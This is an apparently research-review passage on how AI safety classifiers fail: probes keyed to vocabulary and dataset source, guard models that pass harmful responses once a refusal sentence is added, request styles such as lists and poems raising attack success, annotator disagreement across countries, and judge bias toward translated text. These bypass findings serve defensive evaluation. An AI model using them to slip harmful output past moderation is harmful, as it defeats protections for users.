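A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input instead of the text itself. Developers are interested in probes because they take much less compute to run than a separate guard model. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary English instructions and questions. The probes were over 98% accurate when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts.

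The team then trained probes on one pair of collections and tested them on others. The probes correctly passed 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, which are all harmless, but caught 0% to 43% of those in HarmBench and AdvBench, which are all harmful. The probes therefore classified most prompts from the new collections as harmless, whether or not they actually were.

In the next experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent but kept the sentence structure. A request for instructions to build a weapon might become one for instructions to bake bread. The team trained probes on the original harmful prompts and tested them on these cleaned versions. Finally, GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts to change their structure too. The table shows the results for AdvBench, with harmless training prompts from Alpaca.

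| Model whose state the probe read | Accuracy with original prompts | Cleaned prompts correctly passed | Cleaned and reworded prompts correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probe correctly passed 24.4% of the prompts once they were no longer harmful, and still flagged the other 75.6% as harmful. Across four harmful collections and two harmless ones, it never correctly passed more than 37%.

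This is good evidence that the probes had learned how AdvBench prompts are built. The recovery after rewording is weaker evidence of which structural features mattered, because the probes tended to pass unfamiliar text anyway, and any thorough rewording might have had the same effect. The probes also reacted to vocabulary. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words in innocent contexts.

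Much simpler classifiers did almost as well on the original collections. Naive Bayes, which counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. Probes of a model's first layer, which does little more than look up the words, were 94% to 98% accurate.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether prompts were harmful, and the models answered correctly about 96.5% to 100% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that understanding. However, this test used only the original prompts, on which counting words also works well. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would be a better test.

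### Removing the most predictive words

Another way to test a classifier is lexical ablation, in which researchers remove the words that best predict the label and measure how much performance falls. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) did this with probes for malicious intent. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one (1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Ablation lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10.

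A score that low means that the harmless prompt now got the higher harm score in at least nine pairs out of ten. Probes that had only lost their information would have scored about 0.5, so something in the remaining text must have pushed the scores the wrong way. The result shows that the probes depended heavily on the removed words, but not that the remaining text held no information about intent. Removing words can also make a harmful request less harmful or impossible to understand.

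*The Illusion of Intent* therefore includes a second test with harmful and harmless prompts that share vocabulary, and this test exposed further weaknesses. Training on such pairs substantially improved the probes in a small pilot. HaloGuard's matched pairs rely on the same principle.

Classifiers that depend on vocabulary hinder people who work on sensitive subjects. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes frequently flag harmless biology questions because of their technical terms. It proposes requiring evidence from several parts of a text before a probe flags it. The study also found that probes still worked when a cipher disguised the letters, with AUROC up to 98.85%, so they cannot have been matching spellings. However, the model may have decoded the text internally and represented the same alarming words.

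### Request style as a sign of innocence

Style can also make a model less cautious. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on 2,134 requests from seven benchmarks, both in full and with style patterns such as "create a list of" removed. The attack success rate was higher for the full requests in 32 of the models.

Part of this difference may arise because a subject without a verb may no longer be a request, and a model could answer it with a general description that no judge would consider harmful. The training experiment in the same study is more convincing. The team trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless instructions in different styles, including lists and poems. Each copy became much more likely to answer harmful requests written in the style it was trained on. Mixing in instructions without a style pattern reduced the effect.

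The models had apparently learned to associate a style with harmless requests. Adding a small amount of safety data in the same styles largely prevented this and worked better than the other defences the team tried. Safety data translated into a formal register might likewise give weaker protection against casually worded requests, but these experiments tested formats such as lists and poems, not levels of formality.

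### Testing on a dataset left out of training

The classifiers in these studies looked accurate because their test prompts came from the same sources as their training prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates scores. It combined 18 datasets, with 105,000 prompts in total, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions in documents and ordinary harmless text. Fomin merged two closely related datasets for testing, which left 17. Six of these contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier that recognised one of these 11 datasets could label its prompts correctly from their source alone.

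In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher mixes the data from all 17 datasets, divides it into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test. Every dataset therefore appears in both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains on 16 datasets and tests on the one left out, repeats this for each dataset, then pools the predictions and calculates a single score.

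Fomin ran both procedures with probes on four models. The scores are AUROC:

| Model | Ordinary cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four probes score about equally well on the ordinary test but differ clearly on the stricter one. Datasets with a single label cause only part of the gap between the tests. On five datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, the Llama probe's accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training.

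A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so the model's internal state contains ample information about a prompt's source. To find out whether the safety classifier used such information, Fomin trained it on features from a sparse autoencoder. This tool rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, most of them zero, each of which ideally represents one concept. The classifier gives every feature a weight, and Fomin calculated how much of that weight remained when a dataset was missing:

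*r* = the smallest value of *w*(without dataset *i*) / *w*(with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. Its weight is 1.9 without dataset A and 0.4 without dataset B, so the ratios are 0.95 and 0.2, and *r* is 0.2. Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if *r* was 0.5 or lower. For Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts. For Gemma, the share was 44%.

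These percentages depend on the cut-off. For Llama, the figure is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. The definition can also count useful features as shortcuts. If only one dataset contains malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, a feature that correctly detects them will lose its weight when that dataset is left out.

Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing all 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier changed its score by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Seven standard methods for helping a classifier generalise also failed to close the gap.

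Some of the gap must come from new kinds of attack rather than shortcuts, since leaving out a dataset can remove the only examples of an attack. But in the Llama test, only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts were caught, the lowest accuracy of the 17 datasets, even though the training data still included AdvBench, another collection of direct harmful requests. HarmBench's unusual categories, such as requests for copyrighted text, could explain part of this.

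### Refusal wording in responses

Guard models that check responses can learn a different shortcut, which is to treat refusals as safe. Teams usually get safe responses to harmful prompts from models that refuse, and harmful responses from models without safety training. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines the resulting imbalance in two English training sets. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

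A response can contain a refusal and still be harmful, for example if the model apologises and then answers anyway. To test whether guard models recognise this, Feng and colleagues added a standard refusal sentence to otherwise unchanged harmful responses. They repeated the test with control sentences that were not refusals, including a fact about geography. The table shows the share of all harmful responses that a guard model originally flagged but passed after at least one of three sentences was added.

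| Guard model | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard flagged only 67.4% of the harmful responses before the refusal sentences were added, so the sentences reversed about 56% of its correct decisions. The controls show that adding an arbitrary sentence does not have this effect. Wording alone does not explain it either, because a fragment of a refusal sentence that expressed no refusal had no effect, and more complete refusals had larger effects.

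The two guard models trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it were barely affected. Aegis2 includes 5,200 additional safe responses that do more than refuse, for example by explaining a danger or offering different help. This fits the idea that imbalanced training data causes the shortcut, but the guard models also differ in other ways. Training the same model on balanced and imbalanced versions of one dataset would test this more directly.

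The position of the refusal mattered less than it does in chat models, where safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Feng and colleagues averaged the effect over seven guard models, excluding the two trained on Aegis2 data. On WildGuardTest, 16.4% of harmful responses escaped detection with the refusal at the beginning, 7.7% with it in the middle and 12.2% with it at the end. On a second test set, placing the refusal at the end was most effective, with 25.3% escaping detection.

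The team reduced the effect by switching off a few components inside each guard model. With the refusal at the beginning, the average on WildGuardTest fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guard models remained about as good at detecting harmful responses and recognising real refusals, so the shortcut is evidently unnecessary for either task.

The position of text in a prompt is a larger problem in defences against prompt injection, which are meant to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in its input. Models trained with these defences can become more likely to reject harmless text if it comes late in a prompt, apparently because malicious instructions often appear there in the training data.

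### When a cue is worth using

A good objection to many of these studies is that a word that appears mainly in harmful requests is real evidence of harm, so a classifier that ignored it would make more mistakes. Phrases such as "without getting caught" are rare in innocent requests, and many people who ask for harmful help don't try to hide it.

Tasawong and colleagues' attempt to reduce WildGuard's dependence on keywords supports this reply. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroyed most of its meaning but kept its vocabulary, and gave the result to WildGuard. They then subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score:

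adjusted score = original score − *α* × *λ* × shuffled score

Here *α* sets the strength of the correction, and *λ* depends on how many of the prompt's words are associated with the chosen label. The table shows WildGuard's average results on the six test sets with no correction and with *α* at 1. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier catches.

| Keywords discounted | Precision | Recall |
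|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 93.6% |
| Harm-associated | 75.0% | 86.3% |
| Safe-associated | 65.1% | 95.0% |

Discounting harm-associated words prevented some of WildGuard's false alarms but raised the share of harmful prompts it missed from 6.4% to 13.7%, because those words had also contributed to its correct decisions.

These are still benchmark results. ToxicChat provides a closer approximation to real traffic because it consists of requests that people typed into a public chatbot. Tasawong and colleagues' vocabulary measurements make it possible to compare how well the same cues separate harmful from safe prompts there and in WildGuard's training data:

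| Cue and dataset | Share of words in safe prompts | Share of words in harmful prompts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-associated, WildGuard training | 16.5% | 34.4% | +17.9 |
| Harm-associated, ToxicChat | 23.8% | 30.5% | +6.7 |
| Safe-associated, WildGuard training | 33.0% | 9.6% | −23.4 |
| Safe-associated, ToxicChat | 10.7% | 8.5% | −2.2 |

Harm-associated words are still more common in harmful requests from real users, but the difference is only about a third as large. The difference for safe-associated words, many of which mark questions, almost disappears. The reply therefore seems right about alarming vocabulary and mostly wrong about sentence form. ToxicChat comes from the users of one service, and real traffic may have other cues that a word list from WildGuard's data would miss.

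Even a cue that correlates with harm can cause many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a phrase appears in 30% of the harmful ones and 3% of the others. It will appear in 30 harmful requests and 297 harmless ones. A request with the phrase is about nine times as likely to be harmful as the average request, but more than 90% of requests with the phrase are harmless. A developer could reasonably use such a phrase to choose which requests to send to a better classifier, but not to block them.

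The false alarms also mainly affect certain groups, such as biologists or speakers of a dialect that annotators have treated as offensive. An average error rate can hide this because these groups may be a small part of the test data.

### What carries over to translated data

Apart from the hate speech results in Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans, these experiments used English or mainly English data. None compared classifiers trained on translated prompts with those trained on native ones, so they don't directly estimate how often translation creates a shortcut.

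A translated dataset keeps the labels of its source, so if every refusal in the English data is labeled "unharmful", every refusal in the translation will be too. If English questions are mostly safe and English commands mostly harmful, that pattern will also carry over, since most languages distinguish questions from commands. A guard model trained on an imbalanced dataset translated into 20 languages would probably learn the same shortcut in all of them.

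Predictions about individual words are less certain. An English word with both violent and innocent meanings may correspond to two unrelated words in another language, which would remove the ambiguity that causes false alarms in English. Languages with many word endings spread each word over several forms, so a classifier sees each form less often. A translation system that always chooses the same equivalent would strengthen a keyword cue, while human translators who vary their wording would weaken it. Similarly, translating sentence pairs separately reduced word overlap in the 2020 study of translation artifacts.

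It is also unknown whether guard models use translationese as a cue. Fomin's dataset classifier shows that a model's internal state can reveal where a prompt came from, and a translation system might leave a similarly recognisable trace. A team could check this by adapting leave-one-dataset-out testing. They would hold out all the prompts from one translation system, train on the rest, and compare the score with the one they get when they hold out a random sample of the same size. To separate style from content, every system would need to translate the same prompts, and all versions of a prompt would need to stay on the same side of the train-test split.

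## Disagreement among human annotators about harm

Researchers calculate a safety classifier's accuracy by treating the recorded labels as correct. But people often disagree about whether a prompt is harmful, and translation can add reasons to disagree.

### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected safety ratings for two sets of chatbot conversations. They excluded 19 of the 123 people who rated the smaller set, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

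Unclear guidelines can lead people with the same opinion to choose different labels. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use red-team datasets. Two found it hard to decide whether a model violates copyright by supplying the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song, and therefore whether to count the answer as a successful attack. One of the two had removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because their labels did not fit his understanding of the law.

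Norms and laws also differ between countries. A foreign researcher working in South Korea told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that he struggled to judge whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country was different. Clearer guidelines could settle this only by specifying which country's law applies.

Unnatural wording can make a prompt's intent unclear. A literal translation of "How do I get my boss off my back?" might seem to describe a physical struggle. One annotator may guess the idiom and label the prompt safe, while another may see a plan to hurt someone.

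A team can reduce disagreement by discarding careless annotators, clarifying its guidelines and rewriting awkward prompts. But when annotators disagree because their countries' laws differ, the team can resolve the disagreement only by choosing one country's law. An overall agreement score does not distinguish these causes of disagreement. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they still need better ways to separate sincere differences of belief from noise.

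### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who label prompts at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose annotators A and B label the same 100 prompts:

| | B: harmful | B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| A: safe | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on 80 prompts. A calls 45% of the prompts harmful and B calls 35% harmful. If they chose at random but kept those rates, they would both say "harmful" 0.45 × 0.35 = 15.75% of the time and both say "safe" 0.55 × 0.65 = 35.75% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 51.5%, and

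kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The score also depends on how common each label is. If A and B had the same 20 disagreements but agreed on 5 harmful prompts and 75 safe ones, they would still agree 80% of the time, but kappa would be only 0.23. Kappas from datasets with different shares of harmful prompts are therefore hard to compare.

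Weighted kappa adapts Cohen's kappa to graded labels by counting large differences more heavily than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that can handle more than two annotators. Like kappa, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

### Agreement among native speakers

RTP-LX, the toxicity benchmark in 28 languages, provides one of the broadest measurements of this disagreement. De Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024) had professional translators adapt 1,000 English prompts to each language. The researchers also added 50 to 100 prompts per language that concerned the local culture, contained no explicit toxicity and were hard to translate into English. Annotators scored overall toxicity on a five-point scale and seven narrower harms, such as bias and violence, on three-point scales.

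Weighted kappa was 0.62 ± 0.2, which the team describes as substantial agreement. Annotators could run a test and ask questions before they started, which should have reduced confusion about the guidelines. They also received a shared value system to consult when in doubt. Doubt is most likely on prompts where norms differ, so the score may partly reflect how consistently annotators applied the shared values rather than how much their own views agreed.

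*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) is a three-part benchmark in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. The general part contains 600 prompts and responses from English safety datasets, which Google's system translated and annotators then edited to sound natural. For the "in-the-wild" part, native speakers proposed 1,338 local topics and wrote safe and harmful prompts about them. The "content generation" part is based on things people should not do in a particular country. A language model filled in templates to create requests that encouraged or explained these things, and GPT-4o wrote the responses.

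Four annotators labelled each item in the content generation part as safe, sensitive or harmful. "Sensitive" meant that a text might upset some people but would not hurt anyone. The team introduced this label for subjects such as the Thai monarchy. Insulting the royal family can have legal consequences in Thailand, but criticising it is not illegal. Annotators disagreed about whether requests for such criticism were safe.

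The table shows Krippendorff's alpha with all three labels, and after the team reduced them to safe and harmful:

| | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Responses | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Annotators seldom disagreed about whether an item was safe or harmful. Most disagreements were about whether it was sensitive.

The sensitive label is hard to interpret because the team also gave it to items without a clear majority. A prompt that two annotators call safe and two call harmful gets the same label as one that all four consider sensitive, although the annotators disagree only in the first case.

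Across the seven language sets, 52% of the content generation prompts are sensitive, 25% are safe and 22% are harmful. Guard models label text only as safe or harmful, so the team counts sensitive prompts as safe when testing the models. Counting them as harmful would raise the harmful share from 22% to 75%. The team counts sensitive responses as harmful, however, because a risky answer can do damage that a risky question cannot.

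The share of harmful prompts ranges from 4% in the Burmese set to 40% in the Filipino set. These figures do not measure national attitudes, because the topics differ between countries and there were few annotators. All 50 annotators were students at leading universities. Only three spoke Filipino, although the team reports four labels for every item.

### The same English posts in five countries

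A fair comparison between countries requires people in each one to judge the same text. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) did this with CREHate, a collection of 1,580 English posts. Five people in each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled every post as hateful or not, and the majority label in each country became that country's label for the post. Because everyone read the original English, translation could not have caused any of the disagreement.

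The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. They split four to one on 25.5% and three to two on the remaining 18.3%. A single majority label would therefore contradict at least one country's label on 44% of the posts.

Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain, and averaged 78.8%. To see how much of the disagreement came from nationality, the team repeatedly drew two random groups of five from each post's 25 annotators and compared their majority labels. These mixed groups agreed 81% of the time on average.

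Nationality therefore had a modest average effect of about two percentage points, and a larger one of seven points for Singapore and South Africa. Most of the disagreement between countries would also occur between two random panels of five. However, the random panels included people from all five countries, so some of their disagreement also reflects nationality. Two panels from the same country would be a better baseline.

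Data quality may explain part of Singapore's difference from the other countries. Singaporean annotators agreed with one another least (alpha of 0.344, compared with 0.462 for Americans), and a panel with noisier labels will agree less with every other panel. The team also recruited the Singaporeans through a platform it used for no other country.

Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the posts that divided the countries for likely reasons. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity, especially sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjective factors such as personal bias and sensitivity to swearing. In other cases, readers lacked information. For example, people outside Singapore might not recognise a post's reference to the repeal of Section 377A, a Singaporean law against sex between men. These explanations are uncertain because the two researchers who assigned them initially agreed only moderately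 (kappa = 0.556).

Hate speech is also more contested than many other subjects in red-team data. Annotators would probably disagree much less about a plain request for help with a violent attack.

### Rater groups and experts

People in the same country can also differ in systematic ways. Aroyo and colleagues asked Americans to each rate the same 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers, and had 104 raters left after removing careless ones. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a "yes" to any of them counted as an unsafe rating. The larger set of 990 conversations had 60 to 70 ratings each from people in India and the United States.

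In the smaller set, the ethnic group with the most internal agreement depended on the measure. White raters had the largest majorities, while Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, which usually corrects for chance agreement. Both can be true because a group that gives most conversations the same label will have large majorities, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance.

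In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. With 104 raters, random mistakes should mostly cancel out, so the gap probably reflects different standards. The experts write the rating guidelines and may apply the company's policy to conversations that ordinary users do not consider harmful.

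Most datasets have only three to five ratings per item, so chance has a much larger effect on the label. Suppose 40% of a population would call a prompt harmful. Most members of a random panel of five would call it harmful 32% of the time, even if everyone understood the prompt and answered sincerely.

### When rewording changes the rating

The same person may also give different ratings to prompts that mean the same thing. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of English prompts from 0 to 100. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed this dataset as part of a broader argument that the ratings used to train models may not reflect stable preferences. The reanalysis identified three pairs of prompts that made equivalent requests in different words and compared each person's ratings within each pair.

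In 70.8% of 281 such comparisons, the two ratings differed by 15 points or less. They differed by 16 to 30 points in 12.5% and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One annotator rated two requests about sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100, the maximum, and 0. In a small follow-up survey with minimal changes in wording, about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores.

This suggests that wording affects harm ratings, but 16.7% is probably too high an estimate of how often it causes a large change. People also change their ratings when the wording stays the same. In another dataset, PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same simple greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so it provides no baseline for this instability. The estimate also comes from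 only three pairs, and the requests may not have seemed equivalent to every reader.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent ratings persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention does not fully explain them. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation, so a team could not avoid the problem by recruiting a particular kind of person.

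Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so filtering this way may remove lenient opinions along with the noise.

PluriHarms is entirely in English, so it does not test how translated wording affects harm ratings. Testing this would require the same annotators to rate a native and a translated version of each request, without knowing which was which, and to rate some unchanged prompts twice. If labels differed on 12% of the native and translated pairs and 5% of the repeated prompts, the wording would probably account for about seven percentage points.

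None of the five datasets provides this comparison. CREHate, DICES and PluriHarms use only English. RTP-LX has human labels for both adapted and locally written prompts, but the two sets contain different requests. In SEA-SafeguardBench's general part, every language has exactly 251 safe and 349 harmful prompts, so the team apparently copied the English labels. In the content generation part, all the label counts are even, which suggests that each English prompt and its translation share a label.

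### What a copied label leaves out

Mistranslation can make a copied label wrong, and so can differences in law or custom, even when the translation is perfect. Growing a few cannabis plants at home is legal in most of Canada but a crime in South Korea. If Canadian annotators label a request for advice on growing them as safe and a team translates the request into Korean, the copied label will not reflect Korean law.

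In CREHate, labels from two countries differed on 16% to 26% of the posts, depending on the pair, which gives a rough idea of how often annotators in another country would dispute a copied label even without translation. New annotators would not remove all of this disagreement, since two random panels differed on 19%. Relabelling is therefore most useful where norms differ greatly, and a larger panel may help more than a new panel of five.

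Copying a majority label also hides how close the original vote was. If three of five English annotators call a prompt harmful, its translation is also labeled harmful, with no record that two people disagreed. One changed vote would reverse the label, so even a slight change in tone during translation could be enough to change it. A team that copied all five votes could identify these prompts and have speakers of the target language check them first.

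Annotators from the target country can apply local norms, but if they read the English version, as AfriGuard's did, their labels do not reflect any uncertainty that the translated wording introduces.

### Majority, graded and community labels

Teams can combine votes in several ways. In this invented example, five people in each of two countries judge three prompts. The table shows how many call each one harmful, and the labels that result:

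| Prompt | Country A | Country B | Majority label | Graded label | Labels by country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear threat | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Harmful | 100% | Harmful in both |
| Ambiguous joke | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Harmful | 60% | Harmful in both |
| Local taboo | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Harmful | 60% | Harmful in A, safe in B |

The majority label is the same for all three prompts. Majority labels suit a filter that must either block or allow a request, and they remove much careless error. If five annotators each make independent mistakes on 10% of prompts, their majority will be wrong on about 1%. But voting does not correct mistakes that annotators share, such as misreading a bad translation in the same way.

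A graded label separates the threat from the other two prompts, so a developer could block requests that almost everyone considers harmful and have the model answer disputed ones with more care. But the joke and the taboo both score 60%, even though people within each country disagree about the joke and mostly agree about the taboo. Averaging individual ratings on a 0 to 100 scale has the same problem, since a score of 50 can mean that everyone sees moderate harm or that half see none and half see extreme harm.

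Labeling by community shows the taboo as a difference between countries. It is the best choice when the answer depends on local law, but each community needs its own panel, and small panels are unreliable. A national majority could still outvote a minority within the country. Lee and colleagues point out that Singapore's Chinese, Malay and Indian residents may judge hate speech differently.

It is also unclear how far a model should follow a community's judgement. SEA-SafeguardBench's guidelines define content that conflicts with a country's traditions or culture as harmful. The Burmese set includes a request for a blog post arguing that it is acceptable to criticise Buddhism, and annotators described the request as obviously harmful. A developer who enforced that label would prevent people in Myanmar from using the model to defend religious criticism. The label is useful evidence of a reaction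 that many people might have, but a developer could reasonably decide to answer the request anyway.

Some researchers predict each person's rating separately. *PluriHarms* reports that this was significantly more accurate than predicting a consensus. Individual predictions could help with matters of taste, such as how much swearing a user will tolerate. They are less suitable for requests that could hurt other people, because the person making the request should not set the standard for what is safe.

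Teams can postpone the choice by publishing every vote with the annotator's background, as Aroyo and colleagues did. Other researchers can then calculate majority, graded or community labels from the same data, which they couldn't do if the dataset contained only the majority label.

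## Language models as judges across languages

Paying a panel in every country is expensive, so most multilingual safety projects get many of their labels from a model judge. The judge can filter translations by checking whether they keep the intent of the seed prompts, label the remaining prompts as harmful or harmless, and score the tested model's responses.

Some projects use one judge for several of these jobs. In the four-language comparison of translated and adapted prompts, GPT-4.1 rated both the prompts and the answers. This saves work, but later steps are then unlikely to correct earlier mistakes. Suppose 100 translations have lost their harmful meaning and a judge misses 20% of them, so 20 remain after filtering. A different judge that made unrelated mistakes at the same rate would mislabel only about 4 of those 20, but the same judge might mislabel them all because it would probably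 repeat its mistakes. It might then count ordinary answers to those prompts as successful attacks.

A judge's preference for a certain style could pass through the steps in the same way. A judge that favours translations close to English would keep them, and would then overrate the dataset when checking it later.

### The preference for machine-translated text

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* that judges favour machine-translated text over human-written references, most strongly in low-resource languages. They tested this preference in judgements of the general quality of texts such as answers and summaries, not in safety labels.

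The first test used Belebele, a reading comprehension dataset in 122 languages. The team chose ten languages each with high, medium and low resources, and 200 items per language. For every item, a judge compared the reference text with a version that a translation system had translated into another language and back. The two versions differed in length by at most 5%. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the team kept only the pairs in which it made the same choice both times:

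bias severity = consistent choices of the machine version / all consistent choices

If a judge's choice changes with the order in 40 of 200 pairs, and the judge picks the machine version in 40 of the other 160, its bias severity is 25%. GPT-4o's bias severity was low in high-resource languages and much higher in low-resource ones.

The team ran such comparisons in two forms. In the first, both texts are correct and differ only in style, so a judge with no preference would score about 50%. In the second, the machine version also contains an error, so choosing it is always a mistake. The table shows results on the second form for a Qwen3 judge before further training, after ordinary training, and after training with the team's correction, DIBJudge. Aya is a collection of open-ended questions and answers.

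| Test and language group | Before training | Ordinary training | DIBJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, high-resource | 9.1% | 10.3% | 4.3% |
| Aya, medium-resource | 11.1% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Aya, low-resource | 27.2% | 26.6% | 16.4% |
| Belebele, high-resource | 8.1% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| Belebele, medium-resource | 9.1% | 8.5% | 1.3% |
| Belebele, low-resource | 12.6% | 11.7% | 9.7% |

On Aya, the untrained judge chose the faulty text 47.2% of the time in Yoruba and 4.5% of the time in English. But these results do not separate a preference for translated text from a failure to notice the error. A judge that understood no Yoruba would choose at random and pick the faulty text about 50% of the time. In two of the paper's three printed examples, the faulty text is a lightly edited copy of the human text rather than a back-translation, so translationese could not have made it more attractive. Putting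 the error in the human text in half of the pairs would show how much of the effect is a real preference.

Some of the references are themselves high-quality translations rather than native writing. Belebele contains the same passages in every language, so most of its versions must be translations. The test therefore provides weaker evidence of how judges treat native prompts than its description suggests.

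### Closeness to English and predictability

Zhang and colleagues propose two causes. One is that judges favour text whose internal representation is close to that of English. The team measured this closeness at each layer of the model and subtracted the machine version's average from the human version's. If the human text scores 0.60 and the machine text 0.70, the difference is −0.10, so the machine text is closer to English. The lower the difference, the more often judges chose the machine version. However, an appendix to the paper reports the opposite relationship, so the evidence for this cause is uncertain.

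The other proposed cause is predictability. The team measured how surprising each word was to the model, given an English translation of the text, and divided the machine version's average by the human version's. A ratio below 1 means the machine version was more predictable. Ratios tended to be lower when the judge had chosen the machine version. This correlation fits the idea that judges confuse predictable wording with good wording, but it does not establish the cause.

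DIBJudge tries to remove both influences during training. It gives the judge two separate representations of the text. One supplies the verdict, while the other learns to capture closeness to English and predictability, and the team discards it after training. The training minimises

total loss = verdict error + *β* × information kept + *γ* × error in capturing the two influences + *λ* × overlap between the representations

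The weights *β*, *γ* and *λ* set the balance. Penalising the overlap makes the verdict less likely to depend on information that belongs in the other representation.

The paper says that the correction helped most in low-resource languages, but the Belebele results in the table show the smallest improvement for those languages. Overall accuracy still improved. On M-RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses in 23 languages, the larger DIBJudge model scored 91.4%. The Qwen3 model it was built on scored 86.1% without further training and 88.6% after another team trained it on the same data by a different method.

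The gain was much smaller in M-RewardBench's safety category. The larger DIBJudge scored 90.1%, compared with 89.5% for the other team's model, while the smaller DIBJudge scored slightly below its counterpart, at 88.2% against 88.5%. The correction may therefore help with judging general quality but make little difference to safety labels.

### Ranking well but scoring unevenly

Picking the better of two responses is a common way to test a judge, but it can hide a bias between languages. In this invented example, a judge scores the safety of the same three responses from 1 to 5 in English and in another language:

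| Response | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Partly harmful | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Harmful | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The judge ranks the responses correctly in both languages, so its pairwise accuracy (the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher) is 100%. But if a developer accepts every response that scores at least 3, the partly harmful one fails in English and passes in the other language. Subtracting 0.8 from every score in the other language would correct the error in this example.

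*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in eight evaluators. Four were language models that gave scores from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which give each response a numerical score and often guide the training of chat models. All eight scored the same instructions and responses in 23 languages, covering general quality and safety.

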